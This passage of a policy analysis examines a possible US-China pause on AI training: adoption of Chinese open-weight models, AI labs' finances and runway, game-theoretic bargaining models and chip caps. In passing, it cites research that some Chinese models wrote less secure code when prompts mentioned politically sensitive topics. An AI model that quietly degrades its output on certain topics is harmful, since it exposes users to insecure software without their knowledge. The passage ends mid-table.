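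### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

Foreign companies that download Chinese open-weight models can run them on their own chips, so China's chip shortage hardly limits their spread. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies are adopting these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China investigated Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The models are popular because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

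Anysphere built Cursor's flagship model on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer recognized the underlying model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was built into a larger system would take up to six months.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But downloads are a poor measure of business use because they include those by hobbyists and automated systems.

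The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. During a pause, dependence on Chinese models would be less dangerous than that comparison suggests. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. Under a total halt, Beijing would have no better version to withhold, and six months would be enough for a company like DoorDash to switch to another model. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, so the productivity gains from these models go to American companies.

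Beijing would gain more leverage when training resumed and American companies wanted the next version. The House report notes that some new licenses already require large users to negotiate separate terms and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The chairmen's main remedy, an American effort to build competitive open-weight models, would be impossible under a total halt. An American company could release the weights of an existing closed model instead, but China could download those too. American companies could still train an alternative under a ceiling. A strict ban on training could also stop companies from customizing open models with their own data, which is one of the main reasons companies choose open models.

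A halt would give security researchers more time to study models that no longer changed. But if they found a serious flaw, developers might need permission to train a corrected version. This could matter especially for Chinese models, some of which wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to research cited in the House report.

### What adoption adds when training resumes

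Adoption would bring AI companies revenue to spend on chips, though how much they could invest would depend on their debts and investors too. It would also bring them data. Users of a closed American model send their requests to its developer, which could use them to find where the model fails. The developer could also save the requests for later training if the pause rules and its contracts allowed. When Airbnb runs a Chinese open-weight model on American servers, the model's developer gets no such data. Open-weight models could therefore spread worldwide without helping their developers much in training the next generation.

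The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese companies deploy AI quickly and collect industrial data that foreign rivals don't have. In The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the commission's vice-chair, Michael Kuiken, describes an advantage that "over time compounds itself". The argument is plausible for robots, which need records of physical movement that are scarce on the internet. It is weaker for frontier language models, because even large amounts of welding data won't teach a model to write software or do AI research.

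An early lead in adoption may not last, either. Lawfare points out that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a first mover, so a customer who adopts an American model during a pause can switch to a better Chinese one afterwards.

Engineering experience would carry over more directly. Engineers who spent the pause making inference cheaper and more reliable could apply what they learned to reinforcement learning when training resumed. American companies would get more practice because they would run many more chips, though Huawei's less mature software would probably improve faster.

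Higher productivity in the rest of the economy would probably have only a tiny effect on the lead. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. Even if only one country made that gain and its compute rose by the same percentage, its lead would grow by just two to four days under the earlier rule of thumb for converting compute into months. The survey predates the latest models and may be far too pessimistic, but a gain ten times as large would still add only about a month.

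## Which AI sector could better afford a pause

Customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause, but AI companies in both countries have borrowed, hired and signed contracts expecting better ones. American companies have far more revenue and cash than Chinese companies, but their bills are also far larger. The best-funded American companies could probably survive a two-year pause on the money they already have. If the pause lasted more than about three years, Chinese state support would start to matter more.

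### Where the money comes from

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese companies spent $98 billion. That 5-to-1 ratio is much smaller than the 13-to-1 ratio of chips added in 2026, probably because export controls mean Chinese companies get less computing power for their money.

The largest American cloud and internet companies plan to invest $650 billion in 2026. They are paying for most of this with profits from advertising, software and cloud services, which a training pause would hardly reduce, but they are also borrowing more. JPMorganChase expects technology companies to issue 4% of all bonds in 2026 and 10% by 2030, which it calls manageable.

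Laboratories depend more on investors. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. GIC, a Singaporean state fund and Anthropic investor, lists Amazon and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the participants in Anthropic's May funding round.

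China's big platform companies fill the same role as the American cloud companies, but their profits are much smaller. Tencent earned about $27 billion in 2024, compared with $100 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. Alibaba's investment in AI and fast delivery pushed its free cash flow below zero in mid-2025.

The Chinese state also provides longer-term funding. The third phase of its main chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and runs until 2039. A separate AI fund has about $8 billion for young companies, and a national venture fund launched in December 2025 is planned to run for 20 years. Local governments offer cheap land and electricity, along with vouchers for computing time, but they have less to give than they used to because their income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024.

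Chinese laboratories have also begun to sell shares. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about $1.2 billion between them, roughly a seventieth of what Anthropic raised. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for both companies, which come from their listing documents. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), and its 2026 figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, which summarizes the company's amended filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the leaked OpenAI figures.

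| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $2.80 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | $1.04 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | $2.60 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | $5.90 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | $11.60 |

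The Chinese figures are a year old and cover two small companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no accounts. DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund.

### A laboratory's accounts before and during a pause

A laboratory that has rented chips for years ahead must pay for them whether it trains or not, so a pause would save it less than it now spends on training. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. In a draft of the filing, Anthropic listed $518 billion of compute commitments and said that about 80% of them were non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

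A hypothetical lab has $100 billion in annual revenue and costs in the same proportions as Anthropic's in 2026. When a total halt begins, it cancels a fifth of its compute and keeps its staff. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Before the pause | Pause, sales unchanged | Prices halve, use unchanged | Prices halve, use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Compute for customers | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
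| Compute for training and research | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute paid for but idle | 0 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Staff and everything else | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Operating result | −4 | +7 | −43 | +7 |

If sales hold up, the laboratory goes from a small loss to a small profit. What happens after that depends on prices. Let p be the new price and v the new amount of use, both relative to the old ones. The laboratory breaks even when

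100 × p × v = 93

If usage doesn't grow, it can cut prices by only 7% before losing money. If it finds customers for all its idle chips, it can serve 2.9 times as much usage and cut prices by two thirds.

Prices would probably fall, because every laboratory would have spare chips to sell at once. Under a ceiling at the American level, Chinese models would also catch up and compete more directly. Research spending would continue under a ceiling, so the laboratory would lose revenue without saving much. Customers could leave quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or quit with little or no notice. Sacra reports that customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September, less than one quarter's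 revenue.

There is some evidence that use would grow. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, yet its revenue rose 47%. But some of that extra business came from new models, which a pause would stop.

An unprepared pause, which the AI Futures Project thinks might mean switching off most chips, could be much worse. If the hypothetical laboratory lost 80% of its chips and used the rest only to serve customers, it could meet about 70% of its existing demand and would lose some $22 billion a year. Higher prices might offset part of the loss, since chips would suddenly be scarce.

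MiniMax and Z.ai would save a larger share of their costs. If they could stop all spending on research compute, MiniMax's loss would fall by 54% and Z.ai's by 64%. But MiniMax would still spend about three times its revenue and Z.ai about five times, so both would need outside money throughout the pause.

### How long the cash would last

Anthropic's actual bills are set to rise much faster than the example suggests. Its amended filing lists $895 billion of commitments, of which $70 billion is due in the year starting October 2026 and another $378 billion by the end of 2030. The company planned to pay for them through rapid growth.

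At the end of September, Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and the share sale brings that to about $228 billion. Suppose a pause froze its revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, costs other than compute stayed at $31 billion a year, and it paid for no compute beyond its commitments. Anthropic would then run short by about $33 billion in the first year and $79 billion in each later year, and its money would last about three and a half years. If revenue fell by half, the money would last nearly two and a half years.

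This is a fairly cautious estimate, since Anthropic could cancel some contracts and pays part of its other costs in shares. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company generated $3.9 billion in cash from operations in the first half of 2026 despite an operating loss of $693 million. But Anthropic is in an unusually strong financial position just after its share sale. A laboratory with costs like OpenAI's in 2025 would run out of money sooner unless it had a similar reserve or a rich parent company.

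### From share prices to chip orders

Investors would react long before the cash ran out. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated that even the company's earlier $965 billion valuation assumed revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, at least five times the present rate. That valuation also assumed a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40–50%. PitchBook estimates that a margin below 35% would reduce fair value by 70–81%.

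A delay alone would do less damage. If investors expected the same growth to begin T years later, a company worth V would be worth

V / (1 + r)^T

where r is the yearly return they demand. With r at 12%, a two-year delay would reduce the value by 20%, to about $1.2 trillion. But if they stopped believing in that growth and valued Anthropic at five times its current revenue, it would be worth about $340 billion, a fall of 77%.

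*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This gives investors reason to worry, but a mutual halt would stop the rivals too, so Anthropic could lose years of growth and still keep its place. That makes a mutual halt much easier to explain to shareholders than a pause by one company.

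Falling valuations would also affect the companies that own shares in laboratories. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 include a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its Anthropic stake. A fall in Anthropic's valuation would reverse such gains. Amazon would lose no cash, but its shareholders might press it to invest less.

Debt can pass a laboratory's financial trouble to its suppliers more directly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion for Google TPU chips that Anthropic will use. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chip supplier Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, and would cover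 most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Google provides similar support for $15.2 billion of loans to build five data centers.

These guarantees are strong when one laboratory fails while others still want its chips. If every laboratory had spare chips, Broadcom might have to sell into a glut at a larger loss. The same companies would lose orders, owe money under guarantees and mark down their shares in laboratories at the same time.

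Even so, chips would keep arriving for a while. The lenders in the TPU deal pay out in about 16 installments over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. A six-month pause would therefore barely change American chip purchases. During a one-year pause, companies would sign fewer new contracts, but most of the effect on deliveries would come after the pause ended. During a longer pause, the drop in contracts would affect how many chips companies have.

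How far orders would fall is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though they probably account for a larger share of new orders. Suppose American additions continue at the 2026 rate for one year, then halve in each of the next two, while Chinese additions stay level. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

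| Length of pause | US stock if orders hold up | US stock if investment dries up | Chinese stock | Ratio if investment dries up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56 | 56 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| 2 years | 77 | 67 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 years | 98 | 72 | 8.4 | 8.5 |

The ratio starts at 9.7, so two years of falling investment would leave it about where it began. After three years, the US lead would be two to three months shorter than if orders had held up during the pause. Chipmakers and power companies would also have shelved expansion plans by then, which would slow American additions for some time after training resumed.

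### Which side could hold out longer

The American AI sector's funding looks fragile because so much of it depends on the confidence of investors, who can withdraw within days. Anthropic has committed to spend 65 times what its customers have committed to buy, and cloud companies have begun to invest more than they earn from operations.

Something similar happened to American telecommunications companies after 2000. They had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for traffic that came later than expected. Their capital spending roughly halved in three years, and WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in 2002. Other companies later used the cables. If an American laboratory failed during a pause, Google or Amazon could likewise buy its models and take over its chips. The shareholders would lose their money, but the country would keep most of the computing capacity. It might lose a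 larger share of the laboratory's experienced staff.

Chinese laboratories look fragile because they earn little and have fewer sources of funding. Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Beijing is reportedly preparing its own limits. When Meta bought Manus, a start-up whose founders had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing barred the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale, according to JPMorganChase. A laboratory that ran out of money during a pause would have to rely on a platform company, a Hong Kong share sale or the state.

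State money has helped Chinese industries survive downturns more reliably than it has helped individual companies. Around 2010, the state-owned China Development Bank offered solar manufacturers tens of billions of dollars in credit. Panel prices then collapsed, and in 2013 the main unit of Suntech, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt. But the industry kept its factories and engineers, and China now has more than 80% of the world's panel-making capacity. Similarly, the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020, but YMTC, the memory maker it had helped found, survived with state backing.

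Support of this kind doesn't always work. Japan put public money into the memory maker Elpida in 2009, but the company went bankrupt three years later and the American company Micron bought it. In South Korea, by contrast, creditors, including state-owned banks, rescued the memory maker Hynix in the early 2000s. As SK hynix, it later became the leading maker of the memory in AI chips.

If laboratories weren't allowed to train, Beijing would also have good reason to shift money to robots, factories and chips, which could still produce results during a pause. This would hurt the laboratories, but extra money for Chinese memory chips could leave the country with more AI chips when training resumed. The money might also be wasted. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review described a rush by local governments and companies to build AI data centers and cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new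 capacity was unused.

The American sector seems better able to afford a pause of up to two years, provided that companies can sell their spare compute. Over three to five years, the advantage would probably shift toward China, because state funds can wait much longer than lenders with five-year leases. A firm end date would help the American sector more than the Chinese one, because investors can estimate the cost of a two-year delay but not of one that might never end.

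## Why the leader and the laggard value a freeze differently

Before signing a pause, each government would have to guess the net effect of all these changes, and it would agree only if the result looked better than continuing to race. Both governments could accept a pause that made AI safer, even if it shifted the balance somewhat. In the simplest model, the leader can give up more of its position than the laggard can and still be better off pausing. American officials talk as if nearly the opposite were true.

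### A simple model of the bargain

Suppose that a race ends with the United States first, China first, or a catastrophe that leaves neither with anything. Let r be the risk of catastrophe and p a country's chance of coming first if there is none. If coming first is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, a country values the race at

(1 − r) × p

As an invented example, let r be 0.3 and let the United States have a 0.8 chance of coming first. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the United States and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to China.

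Suppose that a pause gives researchers time to make AI safer and cuts r to 0.1. Let q be the chance that the United States comes first after the pause. The United States gains if 0.9q is more than 0.56, so q has to be above 0.62. China gains if 0.9(1 − q) is more than 0.14, so q has to be below 0.84.

| American chance after the pause (q) | Value to the United States | Value to China | Who prefers the pause |
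|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.36 | China only |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.27 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.18 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | United States only |

A ceiling at the American level could easily lead to the outcome in the first row, because Chinese companies would catch up while it lasted. A total halt that preserved the American lead would be closer to the third row. If Washington also used the halt to tighten its chip controls and companies secured their models, the result might be the fourth.

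If q stays at 0.8, the United States gains 0.16 and China only 0.04. The leader gains more because it was more likely to win, so it would lose more in a catastrophe. For the same reason, the United States' chance of winning could fall by 0.18 and it would still be better off, while China's could fall by only 0.04.

The range of q that suits both sides has a width of

(r − r′) / (1 − r′)

where r′ is the risk after the pause. In the example this is 0.22. If the pause doesn't reduce the risk, the width is zero. The pause then only moves chances from one country to the other, and no outcome leaves both better off. The width also doesn't depend on p, so in this model the size of the American lead determines which terms are acceptable but not how much room there is to negotiate.

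### What second place is worth

The example treats coming second as no better than a catastrophe. Bessent has similarly said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

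If second place is worth s, a country values the race at

(1 − r) × (p + s × (1 − p))

| Value of second place (s) | Values of q that suit both sides |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 1 |

A negative s means that a government would rather see a catastrophe than lose, which leaves very little to agree on. When second place is worth half as much as first, China would accept even being certain to come second. The break-even point in this example is about 0.41.

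There is a good argument that second place would be worth something. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a chapter on nuclear weapons by the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that even a country with far better AI could not count on destroying a rival's nuclear forces in one strike. It could never test such an attack, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its systems off networks. The second-place country would be poorer and weaker than the winner, but the winner still could not safely invade it. For a lead of several months, this seems much more realistic than the comparison with medieval swordsmen.

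But governments act on what they believe. In another chapter, Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack preventively because it feared a rival was close to a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. A government with that fear would also put a very low value on second place when negotiating a pause.

### Disagreement about the danger

The two governments don't need to agree about the risk to reach a deal. Suppose American leaders think a pause would cut the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, while Chinese leaders think it would make no difference. China would then accept any q below 0.80, and the range acceptable to both sides would still run from 0.62 to 0.80. If only the Chinese leaders thought a pause would reduce the risk, the range would shrink to between 0.80 and 0.84. A deal therefore depends mostly on whether the leader is worried, because the leader is the side able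 to make concessions.

At the moment, the United States isn't worried enough about AI safety to want a freeze. In June, Bessent ranked China getting ahead as the biggest AI risk, above safety or unemployment, according to 凤凰网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese news report. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

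Beijing also rejected the calls for a slowdown that month, and its foreign ministry described them as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). Singer thinks this reflects the current rivalry more than a permanent position, and that it may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own AI systems. In the model, such a change would add only 0.04 to the range, though it might have a larger effect on Beijing's willingness to negotiate.

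Specialists disagree about whether slowing down would reduce the risk. In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period when neither side knows how close the other is to a breakthrough. A faster and more open race could therefore be safer, and a pause might prolong the uncertainty. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because competition makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. The hacking incidents of July 2026 support Brundage's view of accidents. Kreps's concern about war is a reason to include open reporting in any pause, since a secretive pause could lower the risk of accidents but raise the risk of war.

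Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If the United States puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and China puts its own at 0.4, the range of terms both would accept narrows to between 0.62 and 0.69. If China puts its chance at 0.5, no terms are acceptable to both. Each side can easily be overconfident when it can't see the other's unreleased models.

### Why later promises are hard to trust

Even terms that suit both sides may fail if one expects to be weaker later. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard explanation. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both states prefer. But a state that is growing stronger can't reliably promise not to demand more later, and its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power would shift so quickly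 and so far that the gains from peace can't make up for the declining state's loss.

For AI, racing takes the place of fighting. Suppose the terms of a pause would leave the United States with a q of 0.7, worth 0.63. If China became stronger during the pause and dropped some of its obligations, q might turn out to be 0.55, worth 0.495. Let c be the chance that China keeps the terms. The United States should sign only if

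0.63c + 0.495(1 − c) > 0.56

so c has to be at least 48%. If China's breach would cut q to 0.4, c has to be at least 74%.

China faces a similar problem. Suppose Washington promises terms that would leave q at 0.8 but could use the pause to raise it to 0.9. China would need to be at least 56% confident that Washington would keep its promise, even though the possible shift is smaller, because China has less to gain from the deal.

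The kind of pause determines which country expects to be weaker when it ends. The United States would have more to fear from a ceiling at the American level or a pause of more than about three years, and China would have more to fear from a shorter total halt. Under almost any design, therefore, one side would already have reason to fear the agreement's end when signing it.

American promises are also easy to reverse. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two strongest models, and the company had to switch them off for customers everywhere, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. If Washington offered Beijing access to American models in exchange for staying behind, Chinese negotiators could cite that order as a reason to doubt the offer.

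In the worst case, a commitment problem could lead to war. Philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib warn that a country might attack before its rival gained a clear advantage from AI, reasoning that "a war now is better than a war later" (Goldstein and Salib, 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*).

### The American positions

Bessent's objection that China wouldn't join a pause is a sound argument against a unilateral one. If the United States stopped alone, its chance of coming first might fall to 0.5 while the risk fell only to 0.25, since China would keep training. Stopping alone would then be worth 0.375, far less than racing. But Astral Codex Ten points out that most people who discuss a pause want a treaty that China would also sign. Offering to pause if China does too would be the best way to find out whether it would join.

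Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that slowing down would endanger both ways of winning: reaching superintelligence first and producing the open-weight model that the rest of the world builds on. The concern about superintelligence mostly doesn't apply to a mutual halt, which would stop China from reaching it too. The concern about open-weight models is stronger, because a halt would preserve China's present advantage in them.

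Amodei wants to slow AI progress but keep the United States ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The essay specifies that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and suggests that it could provide a year or two for safety work without the United States losing its lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and again proposed coordination with China on safety alongside firm export controls.

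This opening negotiating position offers China only greater safety. If q stayed at 0.8, China should accept, though it would receive just a fifth of the total benefit. But the June essay also calls for tighter controls and for a coalition of democracies that makes staying outside steadily less attractive. If those measures pushed q above 0.84, China would do better to keep racing.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes a step it considers defensive and another sees it as aggression. The criticism fits the export controls well. Washington can describe them as insurance against Chinese cheating, but they would affect China the same way if their purpose were to keep it permanently behind.

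### The Chinese response

The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) objected especially to Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world.

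Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Stan also quotes Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, who argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Three months before Amodei called for a slowdown, Yao Xu and Guo Borui argued in a Fudan University analysis of the June essay that mandatory safety tests would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers but have little effect on Anthropic, which already does similar testing. They also noted that the essay proposes banning fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, and reasoned that a ban meant to protect humanity's long-term safety should apply everywhere.

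The point about weapons is fair, and it helps explain why Chinese readers doubt that American safety proposals are meant to protect them too. The commercial argument is weaker, because a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. Anthropic has also delayed its own next model, which is hard to explain as an attempt to gain market share.

Most of these criticisms concern who would benefit from a slowdown. They don't show that Beijing thinks AI is safe. In May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together on both AI development and governance, 凤凰网 reports. An offer that addressed China's position as well as its safety might therefore get a different answer than Amodei's essay did.

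### Throttling as a bargaining threat

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, October 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

In the model, if the United States could hold back Chinese AI enough to cut China's chance of winning a race from 0.2 to 0.1, racing would be worth only 0.07 to China. The range of acceptable q would then move from 0.62–0.84 to 0.70–0.92. It would be no wider, but China would accept worse terms. Such a threat can therefore improve a deal for the United States or make a reluctant China negotiate, but it can't create a bargain if the pause does nothing for safety.

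China would probably believe the threat, since throttling would make racing worth 0.63 to the United States, up from 0.56. Washington would find it harder to convince Beijing that it would stop throttling after a deal, because the advantage would still be tempting, which is the same commitment problem as before. Because Washington already restricts advanced chips, it would have to threaten further restrictions or offer to relax the current ones.

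Beijing can also make threats. On June 22 it put ten American organizations, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on an export control list, which bars suppliers from sending them Chinese goods with military uses. The next day Bessent warned of retaliation against anyone who used supply chains as a weapon. If each country can damage the other's AI industry, threats may give neither an advantage and leave both with slower growth and less trust.

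Washington also hasn't decided how to use its controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says the US could trade them away in deals with China or enforce them strictly, but that something in between is more likely. Partial enforcement would make the controls less useful both as a threat and as a concession.

### The objection to Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long slowdown, would give China a much better position than Amodei would. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan would fail for this reason. China would get access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, and Washington would probably reject those concessions. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Even monitoring good enough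 to reveal violations can't give either government a reason to keep accepting terms it dislikes.

Much of the dispute is about r, the risk of racing. In the model, Friedman is right if r is 0.3, because terms that left the United States with a q of 0.55 would be worth 0.495, less than the 0.56 from racing. But if r is 0.5, racing is worth only 0.40 and the United States should accept any q above 0.44. Writers at the AI Futures Project take the danger very seriously, so concessions that look reckless to other Americans can look worthwhile to them.

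Plan A's value also depends on how long the agreement lasts. According to Friedman, the group estimates a 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If failure meant a race at the old risk of 0.5 and a q of 0.55, Plan A would be worth about 0.39 to the United States, slightly less than racing immediately. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since an impaired agreement could still do some good.

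Friedman also doubts that understanding the danger would lead China's leaders to sign, because they might still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposed sensitive research. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise a related problem in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. If that intrusion lowered the deal's value to China by 0.05 in the model, China would reject any q above 0.79, and a deal that merely preserved the American lead would no longer be enough.

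Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back. Each side could then lose less if the other broke its promise, but narrow obligations would also reduce the risk less. They might make a good first agreement but never amount to a training pause.

### Close races and clear leads

Goldstein and Salib argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. In the analogy from their 2025 article, two people race ten miles, and the winner gets $50 million while the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to cover, should probably run. If both start at the same point, they should cancel the race.

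The opposite view is that a clear lead makes agreement easier. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise recommends a longer lead to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks.

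The close-race argument works best for an equal truce. If a deal divided the prize evenly and cut the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, each side would get 0.45. A leader should accept only if its chance of winning without the deal was below 0.64, so the United States would refuse if its chance was 0.8. Risk aversion would raise that threshold. If the United States valued a guaranteed half of the prize at 0.7 of the whole, it would accept with a chance of winning of up to 0.9.

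But a truce doesn't have to be equal. With a chance of 0.8, the United States could accept a q of 0.73, in the middle of the range. Each side would have a margin of 0.11 for bad forecasts or minor cheating, the same as in an even race. A clear lead therefore doesn't prevent a truce if the leader will give some of it up, but neither Bessent nor Amodei has offered to do that.

Cheating is more tempting in a close race. If the chance of winning, p, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, a small secret improvement changes it in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even race and 0.16 when p is 0.8. The same violation would be worth about 1.6 times as much in the even race. Goldstein and Salib expect the opposite where rewards grow faster as a lead lengthens, because the first small gains are then worth the least. That could be true of economic growth, but it fits badly with the race they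 describe, in which the smallest winning margin is enough.

History gives some support to both sides. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control but would keep its bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But Japan agreed in 1922 to hold its battleship fleet to 60% of the American one, knowing that the United States could outbuild it. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the Pacific. Japan accepted this inferior position for about 12 years, until it announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

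The AI race so far doesn't show whether a small or a large lead makes limits easier to agree on. When DeepSeek's R1 nearly closed the gap in January 2025, many Americans wanted to race harder, and Amodei called for tighter chip controls. In November 2023, when the American lead was much larger, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI, but those talks produced no limits on training either. The naval treaty is probably the best guide to a pause today, because the American lead is real but not overwhelming. It suggests that China might accept second place for a limited time if it received something valuable in return, but would have little reason to sign a pause with no end date and no concessions.

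## Limits on chips, construction and research during the pause

Limits on chips, data centers and research could compensate China for accepting second place, or they could protect the American lead. Setting the same chip limit for both countries could change that lead by several months, while freezing each country's stock of chips at its present size would barely change it.

### Three kinds of chip cap

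A stockpile cap limits how many AI chips, or how much total compute, a country may hold. By the earlier estimates, the United States has about 35 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and adds 21 million a year, while China has 3.6 million and adds 1.6 million. The table shows where different caps would leave them after two years, with stocks in millions. The last column converts compute into months using the earlier rule of thumb.

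| Rule | US stock | Chinese stock | Ratio | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 77 | 6.8 | 11.3 | Gains about a month |
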